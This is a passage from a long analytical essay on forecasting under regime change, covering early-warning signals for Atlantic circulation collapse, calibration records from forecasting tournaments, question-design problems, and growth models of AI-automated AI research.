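For small disturbances the last term is negligible, so *d* shrinks at the rate 2√*m*. As the margin runs out, the system recovers more and more slowly. Random shocks then pile up, which increases the variance, and each year's value resembles the previous one more closely, which increases the autocorrelation. If the shocks themselves stay the same size and the autocorrelation starts at 0.5, the signals are:

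| Margin left | Speed of recovery | Variance, compared with the start | Autocorrelation from year to year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 71% | 1.4 | 0.61 |
| 25% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 32% | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.93 |

The square of the recovery speed is proportional to the margin, so if the margin shrinks at a steady rate, the square falls in a straight line. A forecaster can extend that line to zero to project when the margin will run out.

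In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) originally estimated that the circulation would collapse in 2057, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095. Direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures as a substitute. They also assumed that the system approaches its threshold at a constant rate, as they state in a conference summary of the work.

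The data archive *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024) explains a coding error, discovered later, that changed the estimated date by eight years. The journal published the *Author Correction* (2025) the following August. Eight years is a small change compared with a 70-year interval. The assumptions behind the interval are a bigger concern, because the interval doesn't account for the chance that they are wrong.

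Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in 2024 that the uncertainties were too large to predict a tipping date from historical data. They objected to extending past changes into the future, to treating one temperature record as a measure of the whole circulation, and to ignoring changes in how thoroughly people had measured the ocean. Sparse early measurements can change the variance of a record even if the ocean hasn't changed.

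Sampling error alone can make a predicted collapse date unreliable. Suppose a forecaster compares the variance in two consecutive 50-year periods and finds that it has risen by 41%. In the toy model, this means that half the margin disappeared in the 50 years between the midpoints of the two periods. The other half would last 50 years from the second midpoint, which puts the collapse 25 years after the record ends. A 60% rise would put it only 7 years after the record ends, and a 20% rise would put it 89 years after. With the autocorrelations in the table, the standard error is so large that a measured rise of 41% is consistent with anything from a slight fall to a doubling. More frequent measurements would barely help, because values close together in time are so similar.

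Early-warning signals can fail in other ways. If the random shocks get larger, the variance rises even though the system is no closer to its threshold. An unusually large shock can also tip a system that has not yet reached its threshold. Most of the increase in variance comes late, which leaves little time to respond.

van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, could test the signals on a known collapse, because they had produced one in a complex climate model. (AMOC is the usual abbreviation for the circulation.) The standard statistical signals depended on which stretch of time before the collapse they analysed. They proposed watching how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reaches a minimum before the collapse. Estimates based on real observations suggested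 that the circulation was heading towards tipping, but the signal gave no date.

*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used the same climate model to find where measurements best predict the date of a collapse, then applied the method to salinity estimates for the real ocean. It put the collapse between 2037 and 2064 with 80% probability, and the chance of a collapse before 2050 at 59%, give or take 17 percentage points. Unlike the purely statistical estimate, this one has a physical basis, but it assumes that the real Atlantic would tip in much the same way as it does in one model.

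Dates this early conflict with most climate models, which don't simulate a collapse before 2100, according to *Key drivers of large scale changes*, a 2025 review. The review also cites an estimate that direct measurements would need to cover at least 29 to 67 years to detect a decline with 90% confidence. Counting from 2004, that would be between 2033 and 2071 at the earliest, so a government that waited for measurements to show a clear decline might not see one until after the collapse had begun.

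More recent work has not settled the question. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, conclude that the circulation is approaching its threshold. Ben-Yami's co-authorship is consistent with the earlier criticism, since a system can be losing stability without anyone being able to say when it will tip. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) treats full and partial collapses as separate events. The distinction matters because a forecaster who predicts one could easily get credit or blame for the other.

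It will take a long time to find out who was right. The salinity-based forecast gives a 10% chance of a collapse before 2037. If the circulation is still running then, that forecast will score ln 0.9, or about −0.1, while one that had ruled out a collapse would score 0. The gap would grow to 0.9 if the circulation were still running in 2050, and to 2.3 if it were still running in 2064. Even a clear result would be only one case, which is too few to judge anyone's calibration.

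### Asking for a range of probabilities

A forecaster who can't justify a date, or even a single probability, can still give a range of probabilities. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked experts for the lowest and highest probabilities they considered reasonable for five events. These were a major weakening of the Atlantic circulation, loss of the Greenland ice sheet, loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions. The experts answered for three levels of warming up to 2200.

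Nine of the 52 experts declined to give any probabilities. A third of the ranges the others gave covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and some covered nearly all of it. The lower ends of the ranges were more informative. Kriegler and colleagues combined them and calculated that the chance of triggering at least one of the five events was no less than 16% for warming of 2–4 °C above the level in 2000, and no less than 56% for warming of more than 4 °C. The upper limit was 100% in both cases.

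Those lower limits allowed for large differences in how much weight each expert deserved. With equal weights, they rose to 36% and 69%. Even the original limits were well above the probabilities of catastrophe in some economic models of the time, one of which used 1.2% for 2.5 °C of warming. The events weren't the same, since an ice sheet can start to melt irreversibly without causing an economic disaster for centuries. But a vague range can still be useful if its lower end is too high to treat the possibility as remote.

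The experts volunteered, so they may have been unusually worried, and asking about a specific disaster can make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues tried to limit this second bias by letting experts give zero as the lower limit of a probability, which the experts did in 71% of cases for low warming and 10% for high warming. Unlike Bamber and colleagues, Kriegler's team had no practical way to test the experts on questions with known answers.

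For 12 of the 20 possible pairs of the five events, most experts thought that triggering one event would change the probability of the other, and in seven of those they expected it to make the other more likely. A forecast that gave each event a separate branch and treated the events as independent would probably underestimate the chance of several happening together.

Answers like these are hard to score. If an expert gives a range of 10% to 60% and the event happens, the log score could be anything from −2.3 to −0.5. Experts could also protect themselves against a bad score by giving wider ranges. The question was whether each event would be triggered, which includes becoming inevitable, so an ice sheet could pass its threshold decades before anyone was sure it had.

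Most forecasts of climate tipping points can't be checked for a long time, so their calibration is almost untested. Researchers could get some feedback sooner by also forecasting events that should come first, such as whether direct measurements will show a weaker Atlantic circulation by 2035, or whether a particular Antarctic ice shelf will break up by then. Poor forecasts of those events would be a reason to trust the longer-term forecast less.

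## What forecasting tournaments show about distant and disrupted horizons

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organisers score the answers once they know the outcomes. Most questions resolve within a year or two because organisers and competitors want results. A few records include forecasts made 5, 10 or 25 years ahead, so researchers can use them to measure how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon. Nobody can yet do this for forecasts of an ice sheet's collapse.

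Tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

In the best-known study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked specialists for probabilities of political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, summarise the results. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of event. Experts struggled to beat both people from other fields and base rates for changes of leader,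 changes of policy and economic indicators. They did beat random guessing, contrary to some popular accounts.

Tetlock had also asked a few longer-range questions, which could not be scored until 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, along with 40 questions about secessions and border changes. About a third of the forecasters in each year specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 34 specialized in border conflicts.

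| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Both groups still beat the base rate at 25 years, so on these questions the content horizon was at least that long. For borders, though, the lead had shrunk from about a third of the base rate's error to about an eighth. It looks even smaller on the log score, where the forecasters' average loss was 0.51, compared with 0.53 for always giving the base rate.

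The base rate had an unfair advantage, because Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from what actually happened in the forecast period. But it gave Sweden the same chance of building a bomb as Pakistan, so anyone who followed the news could improve on it. A tougher reference forecast would have used one rate for countries with an active weapons programme and another for the rest.

Calibration didn't get steadily worse with the horizon. At 10 years, the average forecast was within about a percentage point of the true rate for both nuclear weapons and borders. At 25 years, it was six points too high for nuclear weapons and three points too low for borders. The main decline was in forecasters' ability to tell which borders would change. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues measured this ability by pairing events that happened with events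 that didn't and comparing their forecasts. For borders, the event that happened had the higher probability in about 86% of pairs at 5 years and 75% at 25. For nuclear weapons, the specialists' figure fell only from 98% to 97%.

This is good evidence that some things are predictable 25 years ahead, but the researchers had chosen slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance. They attribute the result partly to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The result also depends on very few events. All the successes on nuclear weapons came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and specialists had given Iran a 52% chance of joining them within 25 years.

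The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. At a constant hazard rate, a 20% chance in five years becomes 36% in ten and 67% in 25. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower probabilities for later dates than a constant rate implies. They may have expected the hazard rate to fall, but forecasters can easily check whether that is what they believe.

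The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war, and the results show that when no break occurs, the forecasters who thought one least likely score best, whether or not they had good reasons. Specialists in nuclear weapons gave war a 5% chance within ten years and 11% within 25. The other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. Since there was no war, the specialists had the smaller average loss, 0.09 against 0.21. If a war had begun before 2007, they would have had the larger one, 3.21 against 2.63.

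Forecasts of rare breaks also depend on how the question is asked. Tetlock's forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers scored the zeros as 1% to avoid infinite losses, so the log scores depend partly on that choice. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events.

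### Why distant questions can look easier

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has many more questions than Tetlock's study. Charles Dillon's 2021 analysis for Rethink Priorities covered 798 of the site's resolved yes-or-no questions, using its "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The average Brier score was 0.151 for forecasts made within a year of resolution and about 0.168 for earlier forecasts. Those made within a year were very well calibrated, while events happened less often than the earlier forecasts implied, although there were few forecasts at high probabilities.

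Dillon found the same tendency on PredictionBook, an older site for hobbyists, in a larger set of 47,548 predictions. A correction fitted to half the data would turn a 70% forecast into about 64% if the outcome was less than a year away, and about 49% if it was more than five years away. Dillon advises against taking these corrections too literally, since the corrected forecasts still weren't well calibrated beyond a year. Many questions took the form "Will X happen?", and forecasters may have been reluctant to give a low probability to something that sounded plausible.

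Brier scores on PredictionBook improved with distance, from 0.162 within a year to 0.140 beyond five years, probably because the distant questions were easier. Suppose forecasters score 0.04 on easy questions and 0.20 on hard ones a year ahead, and 0.05 and 0.25 five years ahead, so they do worse on both at the longer range. If half of the one-year questions are easy, the average is 0.12. If nine-tenths of the five-year questions are easy, the average is 0.07, so the longer forecasts look better.

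Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids this problem. The pseudonymous researcher niplav did this for both sites in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* and found that forecasts made closer to resolution were generally more accurate. When niplav pooled all the forecasts instead, the correlation between Brier score and horizon was close to zero on both sites.

niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than random guessing. For Metaculus, the answers ranged from less than a day to 5 × 10²⁰ years, depending on the fitted curve and on which forecasts niplav compared. The longest estimate is tens of billions of times the age of the universe. Fitting a curve to average scores is clearly no way to find a content horizon in these data.

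A larger Metaculus analysis, Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023), found almost no correlation across 1,374 questions between a question's Brier score and how long it took to resolve. Only eight questions had forecasts from at least five years before resolution, so the record provides very little evidence about distant horizons.

The community prediction scored worse on AI questions than on questions overall, at 0.230 against 0.151. Someone who knew in advance what share of the AI questions would resolve "yes", and gave that probability every time, would have scored about 0.232. This makes the community prediction look uninformative on AI, but the sample was only 33 questions. Metaculus's own aggregate, which gives more weight to its best forecasters, scored 0.168 on AI questions, so the weakness may have been partly in how the community prediction combined the forecasts.

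### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored these in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

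AI progress surprised both groups. The institute's summary gives the probabilities that they had assigned to the results AI systems achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

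The four questions weren't independent, since better language models would raise all four results at once. If they had been, the experts would have given the combined result about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. It is more reasonable to count the results as one large surprise, which the experts had thought more likely than the superforecasters did.

The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on both subjects, so their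 forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI results alone are therefore weak evidence that experts are better at foreseeing breaks in a trend.

Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields did not differ in accuracy by a statistically significant amount across all 38 questions. The typical member of each group failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that kept to their trends. By this measure, the individual forecasters had passed their content horizon within three years. But the average would hide a forecaster who was slightly worse in calm conditions and much better when a trend broke, and 38 questions are too few to identify such people reliably.

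### Writing questions that still work after a break

A fast advance in AI can make a forecasting question impossible to resolve, as well as making the forecast wrong. In the January forecast of task length, Cotra put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours, but expected METR to be unable to bound a value that long accurately. That implies at least a 20% chance that the true value would be too long to measure accurately.

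The usual solution is an open upper bound, such as a top category of "more than 30 hours". Cotra's figures imply about a 35% chance of that outcome. A forecaster who gave the category 35% would score ln 0.35, or −1.05, whether the true value was 31 hours or 3,000. The question would still resolve, but forecasters would get no credit for knowing how large the break would be.

Another solution is to annul the question if METR can't measure the result, so that nobody gets a score. This creates a bias, because the question would disappear when progress was fastest. A forecaster who wants the best score should then ignore those cases. With Cotra's figures, removing the top 20% lowers the median from 24 hours to about 21, even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed.

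Organisers annul conditional questions when the condition fails. If a question about the growth of task length is conditional on AI research being automated by 2029, and that has a 25% chance of happening, organisers would need about 80 questions with equally likely conditions to score 20. Forecasters may also put little effort into an answer that probably won't count.

One can avoid annulment by asking for the probabilities of three outcomes: no automation, automation with fast growth, and automation with slower growth. Suppose a forecaster gives automation 25% and, if it happens, fast growth 60%. The combined probability is 15%, and

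ln 0.15 = ln 0.25 + ln 0.60

so the score for the combined outcome includes a score for the trigger and a score for the forecast within the branch. If automation doesn't happen, the forecaster still gets a score for the 75%.

Long-range questions also need a rule for what happens if a measure disappears or changes. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) warns that a statistic that is reliable when someone makes a forecast may no longer be reliable when the forecast comes due. Organisers could name a backup measure in advance and specify how to convert between the two. Otherwise, they have to choose a measure after seeing the result, and their choice could determine whose forecast counts as correct.

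A benchmark that changes its questions needs a similar rule. In the fourth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the best score on a regularly updated set of hard programming problems. GPT-5.2's 33% counts as a minimum for the final answer, even if scores fall on later, harder problems. This rule keeps the question answerable, but a high score on one easy set of problems could determine the final answer. A reader pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

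A forecast can also miss because its starting figure was wrong. In December 2024, Cotra forecast that the combined annualised revenue of leading AI companies would rise from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion in a year. It reached $30.5 billion. Cotra later heard that the true starting figure might have been $6.4 billion. The same growth rate would then have given about $24 billion, so much of the apparent error may have come from the starting figure in the question.

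Some of the most important events are hard to turn into forecasting questions. Cotra gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that if the leading company fired all its technical staff, its progress would slow by less than 25%. The definition is clear, but no company is likely to run the experiment, so someone will have to judge what would have happened.

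### Letting people decide the outcome

When no measurement will settle a question, organisers can ask people to judge. The answer to one question in the 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Relying on one person is simple, but that person may change their definition or never state a view. A panel protects against these problems, though it can make the forecasts harder to interpret.

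LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would eventually say that each scenario best matched reality. It then reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that it would happen.

Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", and another thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 30%, although the first is certain "rapid" will lose and the second thinks it might win unanimously. The second could also reasonably answer 0%, because that is the most likely share. At best, the answer is the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will pick that scenario.

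They also objected that even the slow scenario included a good deal of progress, so someone who expected hardly any had no slower option to choose. One of the survey's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that "best matching" was meant to cover such cases, but agreed that the published summary should have included the phrase. The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The correction seems right, and it means the 23% can't be used as a branch probability without further assumptions.

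*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which made better use of a panel vote by asking for the probability of a majority. The milestone was a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert's forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and forecast 2047 for the year.

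The 50% probability for 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree at some point this century that the milestone has arrived. Including the 20% chance that they don't lowers the probability for 2050 to 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall probability doesn't reach 50% until the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 if one interpolates between the published figures. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people.

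The vote also adds uncertainty, because the institute planned LEAP as a three-year project and it's unclear who would be on the panel in 2050. The milestone is much broader than automated AI research, which could arrive years earlier.

The same survey shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the length of the longest tasks that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster until 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, or about five months if the length doubles every 3.6 months.

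For automated AI research, the fourth wave tried to avoid panel votes by asking about its possible effects. Besides the programming problems, the institute asked about hiring, company valuations and data centres:

| Median expert forecast | Starting figure | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million |
| Capacity of the largest data centres | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts |
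| Share of new hires at top technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | about 7% |

The median expert also gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, three companies with five or fewer employees would each report a value of at least $10 billion.

These quantities are easier to check than whether AI has taken over research, but they could change for other reasons. Some panelists expected high valuations because of a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn more without hiring. The forecasts could all prove accurate without showing which explanation was right. A question about who chooses the experiments at an AI company would measure AI's role in research more directly, but outsiders would need access to the company to resolve it.

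### Which practices have a scored record

Averaging forecasts is the best-supported practice. Tetlock and colleagues found that it helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead, probably because much of the disagreement at that distance was noise. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, and none that it beat extending the trend. These results also support publishing a simple reference forecast alongside human judgement, at least for calm periods.

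Specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so the case for relying on them is mixed. Evidence from both websites gives some support for lowering the probabilities of distant events. Applying that correction to AI would be risky, because the surprises on AI in the 2022 tournament came from forecasts that were too low.

Open upper bounds, annulment, fallback rules and panel votes are mostly conventions. They solve real problems, and the reasoning behind them is often good, but these tournaments didn't test whether one version produces better forecasts than another. An organiser could test this fairly easily by giving half the forecasters a question that is annulled if its measure fails and the other half the same question with a fallback rule, then comparing the two groups' medians before anyone knows the outcome.

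More of the 2022 questions will resolve in 2030, including several on AI. The institute can then score forecasts made about eight years ahead, possibly across a regime change, and check whether the people who did well on questions that resolved by 2025 are still ahead.

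## A worked forecast through automated AI research

None of the records in the earlier sections includes a change as large as the automation of AI research. Forecasting past it requires both a probability that it will happen and a model of how it would work.

### When AI does the research

Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much an AI developer can get out of a fixed amount of computing power. Let *R* be the research effort that goes into raising it. A common model is

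growth rate of *S* = *R* × *S*^(−β)

where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, researchers who have already made software 100 times as efficient need ten times the original effort to keep up the same growth rate.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy computers. Once AI systems do it, better software also supplies more and better researchers. If *R* = *cS*^λ, then

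growth rate of *S* = *cS*^(λ − β)

In the growth model of Chan and colleagues, progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. A thousandfold gain in efficiency makes growth four times as fast if λ − β is 0.2, and a quarter as fast if it is −0.2. Li and colleagues added random timing to this model, with ε = λ − β.

In METR's *Notes*, Whitfill and Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that frictions in natural systems usually slow self-sustaining growth long before it becomes infinite. Nobody knows where those frictions begin for AI research.

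### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates the feedback between AI progress and AI research in three stages. AI systems first take over coding, until they reach the "automated coder" milestone. They then get better at "research taste", judging which experiments are worth running, until they become superhuman researchers. The third stage is a "takeoff" towards AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At each stage, simulated progress increases the amount of research, which changes the pace of the next stage.

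The modellers have had trouble deciding how capable an automated coder must be. They used to express this as the length of task it must complete. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the required length, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

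In August the modellers gave most weight to a different measure, coding "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1)/(uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other inputs move the date by much less than the 21 years that a single task-length parameter could:

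| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's figures | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift is only 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The August forecast combined this method with extrapolations of task length and company revenue. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

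The forecast is also conditional on progress going as fast as technically feasible, so readers have to allow for regulation or a voluntary slowdown themselves.

The modellers then adjusted the output by judgement. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The change cuts the average hazard rate up to 2030 from about 0.35 to 0.27 a year.

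Halstead randomly assigned each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, to allow for automated hardware research, which the model leaves out. A quarter of the simulations also got a minimum of six months, in case some research steps can't be hurried. A twelve-year takeoff therefore had a three in four chance of being shortened, and a one-month takeoff had a one in four chance of being lengthened to six months. These limits are guesses, but they address specific omissions, and readers can substitute their own.

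Adjusting a model's forecast by judgement doesn't always improve it. The group's previous model gave December 2028 for an earlier milestone similar to the automated coder, and Lifland moved the date to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August, Lifland still thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

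They made the November forecast after METR's assessment of Anthropic, which their own model had considered very unlikely. One response was to filter the model. They kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 and discarded the rest. They also tried several simple extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
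| Recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but even with the most aggressive inputs it would keep fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations, all from the edge of the range. When the modellers also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. If something outside the model caused part of the acceleration, the surviving simulations would overstate AI's effect.

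### Kwa's smaller model

Kwa's model for METR has eight parameters and three deliberately cautious assumptions. Software efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year, with no extra acceleration in task length. AI never automates quite all of the research. And people have to do every task that AI can't, so the remaining human work limits the pace. If *f* is the share of tasks that AI can do, *L* is human labour and *C* is computing power, the growth equation becomes

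growth rate of *S* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(−β)

At 50% automation, each person can concentrate on the remaining half of the tasks, which doubles effective labour. At 99%, effective labour is 100 times what it would be without automation. But α is around 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's range, so this hundredfold increase raises research output only about 2.6-fold.

The automated share follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of *CS*, with steepness *v*. Far along that curve, 1/(1 − *f*) grows in proportion to (*CS*)^*v*, so the overall exponent on *S* is α*v* − β. In Kwa's ranges, α*v* is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. The exponent is therefore negative, and software progress fades in every simulation unless computing power or staff keep growing. A forecaster who uses this model is assuming that better software alone can't sustain an acceleration.

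The model still reaches 99% automation in the early 2030s because the other inputs grow quickly. Kwa assumes that computing power multiplies by 2.6 a year until 2029. Together with software, this gives 13-fold growth a year. From a starting share of 37.5%, with *v* in the middle of its range, reaching 99% requires about a two-millionfold increase, which at a constant 13-fold a year would take until about September 2031. In the simulations the pace can change, and Kwa gives the median date as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.

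The forecast date depends heavily on the steepness of the curve. In the same constant-pace calculation, one end of Kwa's range for *v* gives a date around the start of 2029, and the other gives mid-2034. Past data can't narrow the range much, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

Kwa's forecast also ends before the takeoff. The model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it could miss a large acceleration once AI systems choose experiments better than people do. Ending there limits what the model can forecast, but it also means the forecast doesn't depend on assumptions about a stage for which there is even less evidence.

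### The break in OpenAI's training record

In November, OpenAI published a longer record of its progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should compare their progress by pretraining loss. During pretraining, an AI model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average log score of those predictions with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

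*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it would in five years at the old rate.

AI-driven research could produce such a break, but so could a backlog of delayed improvements. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Ordinary human research and a delayed increase in computing power might explain most of the fall. gw doesn't claim to know this, but considers it the default explanation.

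A company can use up a backlog only once, so if gw is right, the loss should return to a slower decline after OpenAI has caught up. If the steep decline comes from AI doing the research, it should continue or get steeper. Both explanations predict a steep fall in 2026, so we can't yet tell from the record which is right.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results.

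The opposite also seems to happen, since the break in the loss has no match in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output. METR presented the hypothesis in a note that had less review than its main reports.

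Even the size of a break can depend on where one puts it. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that, on Anthropic's version of the index, a break at Claude Opus 4.5 raises the pace from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, an acceleration of 1.9 times. Moving the break to the next model, Opus 4.6, raises the new pace to 67.4 points a year and the acceleration to 4.3 times.

METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled has similar problems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

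In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Suppose software and training compute each contribute half of normal progress. If compute stays on trend, software has to contribute three times its usual amount. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become nine times as productive to triple software progress. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrived at roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up in informal polls of Anthropic's staff.

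Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that Anthropic may also have put more computing power into experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but it did not rule out an increase in experimental compute. Doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to do it.

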